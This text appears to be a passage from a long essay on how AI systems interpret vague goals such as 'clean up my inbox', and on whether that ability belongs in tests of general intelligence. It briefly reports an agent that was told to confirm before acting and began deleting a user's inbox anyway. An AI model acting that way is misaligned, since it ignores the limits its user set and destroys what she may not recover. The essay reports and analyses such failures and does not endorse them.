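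The two purchases of beef get the same marks, but only one is a failure of interpretation. The servant could have mentioned the guest, but he had no way to know that the meat was bad. A fair test should therefore use a qualified form of endorsement, in which a reading counts as good if the speaker would accept it as reasonable once she knew what the hearer had done and what else he could have done. She should judge by concerns she already had when she spoke, and make allowance for what he could not have found out. Her words, earlier thoughts and interests are then all evidence of what she would accept.

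This standard won't always pick out one answer. Wittgenstein remarks that it is not always clear what to call the point of an order. If the order is to teach the children a game, snakes and ladders and hide-and-seek are equally good choices, so an examiner should accept either but reject gambling with dice.

### Goal inference as a calculation

The hearer has to act before he can see whether the speaker approves, so he has to estimate what she wants. Researchers write this estimate, called goal inference, as an application of Bayes' rule:

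P(g | u, s) ∝ P(g | s) × P(u | g, s)

Here g is a possible goal, u is the speaker's utterance and s is the situation. The left-hand side is the probability that she has that goal, given her words and the situation. P(g | s) is the prior, or how likely the goal was in that situation before she spoke. P(u | g, s) is the likelihood, or the chance that someone with that goal would have used those words. ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the hearer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

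Suppose a woman with 9,000 emails tells her assistant to "clean up my inbox". The assistant considers three things she might want.

| Possible goal | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Probability after hearing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletters out of sight but kept | 50% | 35% | 0.175 | 70% |
| Old emails deleted to free space | 25% | 25% | 0.0625 | 25% |
| Waiting messages answered | 25% | 5% | 0.0125 | 5% |

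The probability of the "answering messages" interpretation falls from 25% to 5% because someone who wanted that would probably have asked for help with her replies. This reasoning goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. They expect her to be truthful and relevant and to say about as much as they need, so they can draw conclusions from what she says and what she leaves out. Rational speech act theory expresses Grice's idea, which belongs to the branch of linguistics called pragmatics, in terms of probabilities.

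The prior comes from knowledge of the situation, including what the speaker has been doing. Suppose the woman spent the previous evening moving newsletters into an archive folder and stopped halfway. Archiving frees no space, so she is unlikely to have done this if she wanted space. If her behaviour raises the prior for archiving to 96% and leaves 2% for each alternative, the same words make archiving about 98% probable.

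Inverse planning draws such conclusions from behaviour by estimating, for each possible goal, how likely a sensible person with that goal would have been to take the observed actions. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) make the probability of an action proportional to e^(−βQ). Q is the expected cost of reaching the goal by way of that action, and β measures how reliably the person chooses actions with a low Q. With β = 1, an action whose Q is two units higher than that of the best action is about 0.14 times as likely.

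Their program combines both kinds of evidence. In one of its test environments, a person and an assistant try to reach one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors that each need a key of the same colour. There are several red keys, and the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" For each gem, the program works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant. It then estimates how likely the person's moves so far would be under that plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the request would be. It assumes that speech takes effort, so people mention only a few important steps of a plan. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible. In another test, set in a simulated household, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out from the plates how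 many to bring.

The plans the program considers include moves by the assistant, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use only what the person does and says as evidence of the person's goal. If the assistant's own moves also counted, an assistant that had stood still so far would conclude that the person must want something that requires no help. The researchers report that their program was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a model of that period, and than programs that followed the instruction literally or looked at actions alone. Its conclusions closely matched those of human raters.

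This is good evidence that the calculation works when someone has already listed the possible goals. The designers supplied the four gems and the household tasks, and the program could go through every possibility. With a general goal, much of the work is drawing up that list. If the woman really needs a separate address for her business and the assistant hasn't thought of that, the calculation can't assign that goal a probability.

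Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence. Gabriel notes that any observed behaviour would be optimal for many different aims, so the conclusion depends on assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people want in situations they have rarely faced, such as emergencies. Nor does the formula define a correct reading. The person in the gem game knows exactly which gem she wants, but someone who says "clean up my inbox" may not yet have decided what would satisfy her, in which case the assistant is estimating what she would accept.

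### When to ask

A hearer who is unsure can often ask. Wittgenstein says that someone who has to guess what he intends "could ask; and I could and should answer him". The assistant in the game with the gems cannot ask, because only the person can speak. For most real assistants, interpreting the goal includes deciding whether to ask and what to ask.

Suppose acting on the right interpretation earns 100 points, acting on a wrong one loses 50, and asking a question takes away 5 but always reveals the right interpretation. If the assistant is 70% confident in its interpretation, acting at once earns 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 50 = 55 points on average, while asking first earns 100 − 5 = 95. If it is 98% confident, acting at once earns 98 − 1 = 97 on average, slightly more than asking.

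In general, an assistant should ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the difference in value between a right and a wrong result, exceeds the value lost by asking. The difference here is 150, so the break-even point is a confidence of about 96.7%, but it changes with the stakes. If the wrong reading would destroy emails that she cannot recover, a loss of 1,000, then even at 98% confidence acting is worth only 98 − 20 = 78, and the assistant should ask. It can therefore be sensible to ask before deleting emails even when asking before archiving them would be a nuisance.

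Asking too many questions can be worse than guessing. Nine questions subtract 45 and leave 55, which is what the assistant could expect from acting when it is 70% sure. With ten, it would do better to guess. Looking something up may be better than either asking or guessing. Suppose the assistant can check how she has dealt with newsletters before, that checking subtracts 1, and that whatever it finds will leave it 98% sure. It can then expect 97 − 1 = 96, slightly more than from asking one question.

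People can't always answer well, either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that values and preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit. If the woman's answer is right only 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 50 − 5 = 80. That is still well above 55, but a question she can answer would help. "What is your policy on retention?" will probably get a worse answer than showing her five old receipts and asking whether she would miss them. Experiments with incomplete instructions can measure how well language models judge when a question is worth asking.

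### Missing information and missing ability

In June 2026 the AI researcher Gabriel Petersson objected to blaming models for such failures, arguing that nobody, however clever, could carry out "clean up my inbox" without pages of preferences. If he is right, even a very intelligent agent may get the task wrong because it doesn't know enough about the inbox's owner.

Intelligence can't replace information. Two people with identical emails may want different things, because one keeps every receipt for her accountant and the other has never needed a receipt. If the assistant can't tell from the mailbox which of them it is working for, and has no way to ask, it can only guess. A test that allowed only one answer in such a case would measure luck. Knowing the person also helps a good deal. Lieber's servant knows which cuts this household puts in its soup, which an equally clever servant wouldn't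 know on his first morning.

But a new human assistant doesn't need pages of preferences to start. She would look at which senders the owner replies to, which messages the owner never opens, and which folders already exist. Suppose 7,400 of the 9,000 emails are newsletters and notifications that the owner hasn't opened for a year, 1,300 are receipts, and 300 come from people. The assistant could archive the newsletters and notifications, ask one question about the receipts, and leave the personal emails alone. This would clear most of the inbox without her learning much about the owner's tastes, and if she had misjudged the newsletters, the owner could restore them within a minute.

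A less able assistant in the same position might ask forty questions, or none, or ask about the newsletters and delete the receipts. Both assistants lack the same information at the start, so they differ in ability, which shows in what they look up, what they ask and what they leave alone. An examiner can distinguish lack of ability from missing information by giving every candidate the same mailbox and the same owner to consult. The examiner can also supply the missing facts and see whether the failure disappears. If an agent still deletes the receipts after reading that the owner needs them for her tax return, missing information doesn't explain the failure.

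The pages of preferences would not be enough, because a rule such as "keep anything important" needs interpretation as much as the original request did. Lieber found the same regress in the servant's eight points. Few owners could write the pages anyway. An owner may not realize that she wants to keep her old concert tickets until someone asks about them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* describes expressing values, goals and preferences as a basic difficulty of the field, and its survey found no research that explicitly tried to make this easier.

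### Reading a goal too narrowly or too widely

An assistant can understand what a user wants but misjudge how far the request extends. It interprets "clean up my inbox" too narrowly if it archives the twelve newsletters on the first screen and reports that it has finished, and too widely if it also cancels her subscriptions, answers her solicitor and closes an account she hardly uses. Those extra actions might make the inbox tidier, but she has not given permission for them.

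Several of Lieber's eight points concern permission. The servant may spend the housekeeper's money on meat, but he has to bring back the change. She could not authorise him to take meat from the neighbour's larder, however much she wanted soup. Similarly, the son who wants to keep his mother safe has not given an assistant permission to move her savings, and he can't give it because the savings aren't his.

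Interpreting a goal well is harder in situations the speaker did not foresee. Suppose the servant finds the butcher closed. He would read the order too narrowly if he went home with nothing when there was another stall across the road, and too widely if he ordered half a cow from a farmer. Lawyers distinguish between interpretation and construction, a distinction commonly traced to Lieber's book (Klass, 2015, *Interpretation and Construction 1*). Roughly, interpretation finds the direct meaning, and construction draws conclusions beyond it. Buying from the other stall is a small act of construction, and the housekeeper would probably be annoyed if the servant didn't do it.

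An assistant can be certain of a person's goal and still not know what it may do to achieve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest accounting for such limits by letting g include the costs of actions as well as the result that the person wants. A program could then assign a high cost to deleting an email. This works for side effects that someone dislikes, but permission is not quite the same, because people can reserve a decision for themselves, for example by saying "ask me first", even when someone else would decide it just as well. In February 2026 Willison reproduced the complaint of a user who had stated such a limit, telling an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", and who then had to run to the computer to stop it from deleting the inbox.

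When an assistant is unsure how much it may do, doing less is often the safer mistake. The owner can ask it tomorrow to delete the remaining newsletters, but she may never recover a letter it has deleted. Sometimes, though, doing less is more dangerous. If the mother is lying injured on the landing and her son isn't answering his phone, an assistant that waits for his permission to call an ambulance has read "keep her safe" far too narrowly.

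## Tests that have been proposed, and how much interpretation each leaves to the system

An assistant that waits for permission while a woman lies injured has made a serious mistake, but the mistake counts against its general intelligence only if general intelligence includes interpreting goals. The argument for including it has four steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations.
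2. The goals people have are mostly general.
3. Nobody can draw up in advance a list that gives the right concrete problem for every goal in every situation.
4. A system that needs someone else to state the problem is therefore not generally intelligent.

Suppose a head teacher wants to raise attendance. In one school, the bus arrives ten minutes after the register closes. In another, some older boys are taking younger children's money at the gate. In a third, the missing pupils are at home looking after younger siblings. A system that could deal with any of these problems, but only when told which one, would be of little use to a head teacher who doesn't know which one her school has.

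### How well the argument stands up

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached the first step by comparing psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most of these describe an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at something, and adapts to situations that nobody could fully anticipate. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) begins its account of general intelligence by criticising this definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* quotes an alternative from Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The argument works at least as well with Wang's definition, since a system that needs a complete statement of its problem is not coping with insufficient knowledge.

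A more serious difficulty with the first step is how wide the range has to be. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a "universal problem solver" is either impossible or an empty idea. If the range includes every problem, it includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. If someone narrows the range until a system can succeed, the system counts as universal only because of that narrowing. Majumdar concludes that a claim of general intelligence has a definite meaning only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources.

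This makes the second step important. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks to pass, and it solves every stated problem but fails at every general goal. It passes if general goals make up 4% of the tasks, but not if they make up 6%. Majumdar proves more generally that if a system fails at some task, increasing that task's share of the total by slightly more than the permitted failure rate is enough to keep the system from passing.

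How common general goals are depends on whether the count includes only requests or also the goals behind them. People make dozens of definite requests a day, such as "Book me on the 8.15 to York." But the man who wants that ticket may be trying to make up with his daughter, and may have already decided that a visit would do more good than a letter. Most requests are probably quite definite, because people have done this interpreting before they speak. The argument requires only that general goals are common and important enough that a system that failed at all of them would miss much of what people want.

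The third step is easier to defend. If thirty yes-or-no facts about a school could each change what the head should do, there are 2³⁰ possible situations, or more than a billion, for this one goal. An objector could reply that a list covering them all might still exist in principle. In a comment on the Daily Nous blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could handle any task with typed inputs and outputs, yet nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who programmed it. On that view, the list doesn't undermine the argument, because whoever filled in the billion entries did the interpreting. A system that instead learned rules covering many schools at once, such as checking which days the absences fall on, would itself be interpreting the goal, so it would meet the criterion.

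The fourth step meets the most resistance. If a machine can solve any problem anyone states to it, from designing a vaccine to proving a theorem that has defeated mathematicians for a century, it seems perverse to deny that it is generally intelligent because it waits for the question. Whether the criterion excludes this machine depends on how it handles a request like the head teacher's, to find the problem whose solution would do most for attendance at her school. If it can do this, it can interpret goals, and the criterion doesn't exclude it. If it can't, because she hasn't supplied a test for "most", then it solves only problems that a person has already made precise, and whether to call it generally intelligent is a matter of definition.

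People also interpret goals badly. Plenty of head teachers would respond to poor attendance by putting up posters, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. In *General intelligence test*, a post about the weaknesses of the Turing test, the researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts that people are stupid in many domains. He thinks that groups with computers and enough time are much more generally intelligent than individuals, and concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree. Still, unlike a system that has no view of the problem until someone supplies one, the head who puts up posters has decided that her pupils lack motivation, and she can give up that view when the posters change nothing.

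If the ability comes in degrees, the fourth step should be stated in degrees too: the more of a problem other people have to state for a system, the less general its intelligence is. This conclusion is weaker than the original but easier to defend. It also suggests comparing tests by how much of the problem the examiner states.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

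Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything it has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
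- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

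An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, so an agent with an expected reward of 0.8 there adds about 0.00078 to its score. An environment of 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576, and even a perfect agent gains less than 0.000001 from it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it would get some reward in almost every environment. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, since no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

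They included reward so that an agent could learn its goal. An agent with a built-in goal would have only that one. Explaining the goal in words would assume that the agent understands language, and even dogs and cats learn little from explanations. Instead, the agent receives a reward, a number that indicates how good its present situation is, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

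In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is "one", because it wins half the time, while "none" and "two" each win a quarter. If the coins were biased, an intelligent player would notice after enough rounds and change the guess. The agent has to find out what earns reward, which is a form of goal inference, but the rule about who keeps the coins is already part of μ.

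To express the head teacher's goal in this form, someone would have to write the part of μ that gives out the rewards. They would have to decide whether a child who turns up at eleven counts as present, whether it is better for a child with a fever to come in, and whether the school may raise its percentage by expelling the ten worst truants. The agent then only has to discover these answers from its rewards, so most of the interpretation is done before the measurement begins.

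E also contains environments in which a simulated head teacher states her goal in words and rewards only results she would endorse. An agent would need to interpret her words to do well there. But if her environment took only 100 more bits to describe than the coin game, it would get about 10³⁰ times less weight, so skill at interpreting people's goals would hardly affect an agent's score.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting does seem wrong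 for interpreting goals, which often has to be done in complex environments such as schools. Preferring simple explanations is a good way to continue a series, but it doesn't follow that simple environments matter most.

Majumdar's own definition comes closer to including interpretation, because it requires autonomy. It assumes a set of goals and a map, Compile, that turns each goal g into a task, which is an environment and a way to score what happens in it. The agent is autonomous if, for goals drawn at random, it performs well enough on Compile(g) with high enough probability. Any further exchanges it needs to refine a goal count against its budget. But Compile is fixed and is not part of the agent. It also takes only the goal, whereas interpretation in Cox's notation takes both the goal and the state of the world. "Get attendance up" will therefore produce the same task for the school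 with the late bus and the school with the bullies, unless the description of the goal includes the facts about the school.

### What each test leaves open

Proposed practical tests differ in how much the examiner specifies. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The machine has to find the kettle, mugs and coffee and work out how everything operates, but the goal is definite, so it has little to interpret unless something is missing. If the house has no coffee, the machine has to choose between making tea, going to a shop and knocking next door, and the choice depends on why someone wanted coffee.

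*The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) proposes a test built around problems where the usual tools are missing. It is named after a television hero who escapes danger with paper clips and rubber bands. The paper's everyday example is a man whose only suit is covered in lint. He has no lint remover, so he winds duct tape back onto its roll with the sticky side out and rolls it over the suit.

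In their notation, Σ is the part of the world that an agent currently knows about, including its own possible actions, and W is everything that an agent of its type could perceive or do. A MacGyver problem has a starting state s₀ and a goal g that the agent can reach from s₀ in W but not in Σ. To solve it, the agent has to extend Σ by exploring, observing or taking advice until an ordinary plan will work. In one example, a robot must move a block without touching it. The robot knows how to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, but every way it knows of moving the block involves touching it. It has to discover that it can cover the block with a nearby towel and push the two along together. In another example, a screw needs tightening and the screwdriver is missing, but a coin can be used instead.

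Sarathy and Scheutz prove that an algorithm can always determine whether something is a MacGyver problem, but that doing so is intractable in general. In practice, an agent may therefore be unable to tell whether it has overlooked a solution or the task is impossible. This is a demanding test of choosing means but not of specifying an end, because g is a list of exact facts that must hold, such as that the screw is tight in both blocks. Resourcefulness probably still helps with interpretation, since a head teacher who can't imagine moving the register by ten minutes will never consider that as the problem to solve.

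Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in 2023 in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. The system has to identify concrete problems for itself, such as what to sell, who might buy it, and why customers are returning the first batch with complaints. This leaves it a large share of the interpretation. But it doesn't have to interpret what counts as success, because anyone can check a bank balance, and the target doesn't settle how it may treat customers. Later trials have given agents real and simulated businesses to run.

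Other proposals test whether a system can do people's jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a criterion from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. He wanted systems that could learn and that people could teach, as they teach a new employee, instead of a special program for each job. How much interpretation this requires varies from job to job. A warehouse picker gets a list of items and shelf numbers, while a head teacher gets a general goal, such as running a school well. Because the criterion covers only "most of the tasks", a system could also skip the difficult ones. If four-fifths of paid tasks came with clear instructions, it could satisfy the criterion without interpreting any general goal.

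In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a more controlled version, the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, has a computer with a browser, video calls and internet access. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

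Ng objects to existing benchmarks because their questions are fixed before the test, so developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. He also objects to the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He reports that in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, imitating human typing errors helped fool the judges, perhaps more than intelligence did. In his own test, the judge decides how much interpretation the task requires. An operator answering customer calls with a script and a supervisor doesn't have to work out most of the problem herself. A judge could instead ask the candidate to find out why customers keep ringing and do something about it, but the rules don't require this.

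Armstrong wants to keep even the type of task secret. He defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't behave stupidly in a new environment, and suggests that examiners should be free to choose any real-world problem, change the rules or cheat. A wider range of possible tests makes it harder for developers to prepare. He also thinks it matters how the system was built, because a module added specifically to catch balls is no evidence of general ability. His readers asked what "stupidly" meant. One suggested that it meant failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals, which would again assume that the goals were clear at the start. Armstrong admitted that the idea was not yet well defined.

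In the Tong test, which researchers in Beijing proposed in 2023, a system is placed in a simulated physical and social world and has to generate some of its own tasks. If it notices a child reaching for a toy on a high shelf, it might fetch the toy without being asked. This gives the system more freedom than any of the other tests, but it is not quite a test of goal interpretation, because a system can choose sensible tasks and still misread what a head teacher means by "attendance". It is a separate question whether a system needs goals of its own to understand hers.

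The remaining proposals are lists. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Four leave much to the system's interpretation: writing a prize-worthy book, writing a prize-worthy film script, making a major scientific discovery, and writing a large program from a plain-language description or from conversation with a non-expert. The other six include following the plot of a new film and putting existing mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. To reach eight, a system would have to succeed at two or more of the first four, but it could pass without the programming task, and so without ever working from a non-expert's wishes.

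Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing ten faculties rather than a list of tasks like Marcus and Brundage's. The faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Each would be tested with several kinds of task that developers have not seen and outsiders have checked. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work.

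The framework does mention parts of interpretation. It lists "goal setting and maintenance" under executive functions, and says problem solving begins with "understanding and representing the problem". But Burnell and colleagues propose no task for either. Their preference for tasks that isolate one faculty may also make interpretation hard to measure. The head teacher, for example, needs to understand a frightened child, remember last winter's flu, reason about a bus timetable and drop her first idea, all in the same week. Burnell and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, and recommend also testing a system on whole pieces of real work before anyone relies on it.

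| Test | Goal | Success criterion | Tools | What the system must work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Whatever each job requires | Machines can do most paid tasks | Those of the job, plus teaching | Little in a warehouse, a great deal in a head teacher's office |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee | A cup of coffee | A strange kitchen | Where things are and how they work |
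| Suleyman's money-making test | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | The bank balance | The money and online shops | What to sell, to whom and how |
| MacGyver test | An exact state of affairs | Whether that state holds | Ordinary objects, without the usual tool | A new means |
| Tong test | None for tasks that the system generates | Levels of ability and values set by the researchers | A simulated world | Which tasks to take up |
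| Armstrong's test | Secret until the test begins | No stupid behaviour | The examiner's choice | Up to the examiner, and may include the rules |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Work that a judge designs | As good as a skilled human | A computer, the internet, training and feedback | Up to the judge |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Ten set tasks | Success at eight | Varies by task | Most in the book, the script, the discovery and the program |
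| DeepMind's ten faculties | Set tasks for each faculty | Rank among a sample of adults | The same as the people have | Little, unless someone adds tasks for setting goals |

### How to score an interpretation

The tests that leave the most interpretation to the system are also the hardest to score. Adams and colleagues insist that the assigned tasks "must be well specified", because otherwise a system may give a convincing demonstration that nobody can repeat or compare with another. This is good scientific practice, but specifying a task well means deciding what counts as success and what the system may do, and those decisions are much of what a test of interpretation should leave to the system.

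An examiner who wants to compare two systems fairly could write an answer key for the school, which might give the late bus as the correct problem. Systems that see the key have nothing left to interpret. If the key is secret, they still have to find the bus, but a system that discovers the bullying gets no marks for it. The key therefore works only if it stays secret and the examiner has arranged the situation so that one reading is clearly best, as with the coloured gems in the experiment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

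Judges can give credit for an answer that nobody expected, but their own preferences affect the marks. Suppose one system gets the bus to come earlier, so that twelve children arrive on time, and another puts a teacher at the gate, so that four frightened children come back. Two judges who agree on these facts may still give different marks. One may prefer the bus because it helps more children, while the other thinks a child who is afraid to come to school matters more than three who are late. Burnell and colleagues note the same problem with creativity, calling judgements of quality highly subjective, especially when the work is entirely new. Ng's comparison with a skilled human helps a little, because a harsh judge will be harsh on both candidates, but it doesn't help if the judge happens to share the human's idea of the problem.

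Judging a system by the money it makes avoids arguments about taste, but luck can decide the result. A system could have a one-in-ten chance of reaching Suleyman's $1 million by staking the whole $100,000 on a single gamble that pays tenfold. If a hundred companies each entered such a system, about ten would pass. Requiring three successes in a row would cut the chance to one in a thousand, but each attempt takes months and another $100,000. Bad luck could also make a careful system fail, for example if its supplier's warehouse burned down.

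Legg and Hutter illustrate the same point with a game. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player has learned to answer "Yes", but in the thirteenth round the man shoots whoever does so. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, at least on average over many environments. With a school or a business, examiners can't tell from a few months' results which actions those were, so they again have to rely on judges to decide whether the system's decisions were reasonable.

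The problem is less severe if examiners only try to identify bad interpretations and don't rank the good ones. The judges who disagree about the bus and the gate will agree that a system has failed if it raises attendance by marking absent children present. This approach fits both Armstrong's idea of looking for stupidity and a standard that accepts any reading the head teacher would find reasonable. The examiner can show several judges the same record of what the system knew and did, and count only the failures that nearly all of them agree on. Such a test can't distinguish an acceptable head teacher from an excellent one, but it could show whether a system interprets goals at all. Experimenters can go further in controlled experiments by hiding a goal whose correct reading they know.

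### The dispute over whether general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that machines had already reached general intelligence. They bring together philosophy, computer science and linguistics, and start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they reject any single decisive test. They argue that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, so one can recognise cases without an exact threshold. They also note that we call other people intelligent without looking inside their heads, and think we should treat machines the same way.

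The comment by Chen and colleagues uses three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models already meet the lower two levels.

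They also grant that current models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires such autonomy, and compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

The comparison with the oracle at Delphi suits a universal solver of stated problems, but it is less helpful on goal interpretation. According to Herodotus, King Croesus asked the oracle whether he should attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. The priestess later remarked that he should have asked which empire the god meant. The answer was accurate, but Croesus had to choose the question and work out what the answer meant for his own kingdom. Similarly, Chen and colleagues defend systems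 that don't set their own goals, but their defence doesn't show whether a system can work out what someone else's goal requires. Their list of evidence includes practical reasoning, which could include that ability, but success on stated problems wouldn't establish that a system has it.

The philosophers who replied on Daily Nous wrote quick comments, and several warned that they were not experts or had only skimmed the article, but some of their objections are good. Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able both to transfer knowledge between domains and to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. He thinks the comparison with Delphi is far too brief an answer to this. His second condition resembles the head teacher's task, although a system could form a new subgoal for her without wanting anything for itself.

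Daniel Story objects that the article's standard shifts. The article begins with nearly everything that human minds can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve a body, it dismisses requiring them as a bias towards humans. His objection can be extended to interpretation. Deciding what to do about attendance is a cognitive task that people do every day, so it should count under the article's starting definition. "Almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but this would be a large one.

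Maudlin attacks the reliance on behaviour. He argues that it is relevant evidence whether an answer came from an unaided human brain or from a machine built by a large team of engineers. His point has some force for a system that may have seen the answer before, but less for one that copes with a school nobody has described. Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that people have general intelligence, and doubts that Turing would have made it. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the article, criticises it for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing. Its author finds the question more troubling than the answer.

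The dispute resumed in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, finds no generally accepted test, so it compares Astra's published results with many proposed tests, including Nilsson's, Wozniak's and the Marcus-Brundage tasks.

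The comparison shows how uneven the evidence is. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Turing test, the AGI Society has to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The Society says the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires agents to infer goals without instructions, and that the organisation behind it does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

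The Society classifies the tests by what they evaluate, but it doesn't separate results on problems someone else stated from results on problems the system had to find. A FrontierMath question is already stated and has one definite answer, so a score of 97.6% is strong evidence of an ability to solve stated mathematical problems and almost no evidence about schools. Huang and Brockman could be right by the standard of the universal solver and wrong by the standard of the four-step argument. Neither gave a standard, so the results can't settle whether they are right.

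The Society also mentions a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI attributes the proof to a more capable internal model and says that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done, and notes that the proof still needs independent scrutiny. If the proof holds up, it will be among the most impressive things a machine has done, but the Clay Mathematics Institute stated the problem exactly in 2000 and described what would count as success.

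## Whether interpretation requires an agent with goals of its own

A machine would not need goals of its own to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, because the mathematicians who posed it already specified what matters. Interpreting a general goal requires noticing what matters in the situation, and some biologists and philosophers argue that only a being with goals of its own can do this. A separate argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would end up changing the goals people gave it. If both arguments were right, nobody could build a machine that interprets goals well and also keeps the ones it is given.

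Suppose a woman is going into hospital for six weeks and asks an AI system to look after her garden. The system can run the sprinklers, see through two cameras, order supplies and send messages to a neighbour. It doesn't know that the half-dead rose by the shed came from her mother's garden, that the council is about to ban sprinklers, or that a hedgehog has moved into the bonfire heap.

### The frame problem

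The worry about relevance goes back to 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to make programs plan by formal logic. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts, a programmer might have to write n × m such statements, nearly all about facts that an action doesn't change. A garden with 50 possible actions and 2,000 facts could require 100,000 statements, including one that running the sprinklers doesn't move the shed. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians later found compact solutions, roughly by having a program assume that a fact stays the same unless a known rule changes it.

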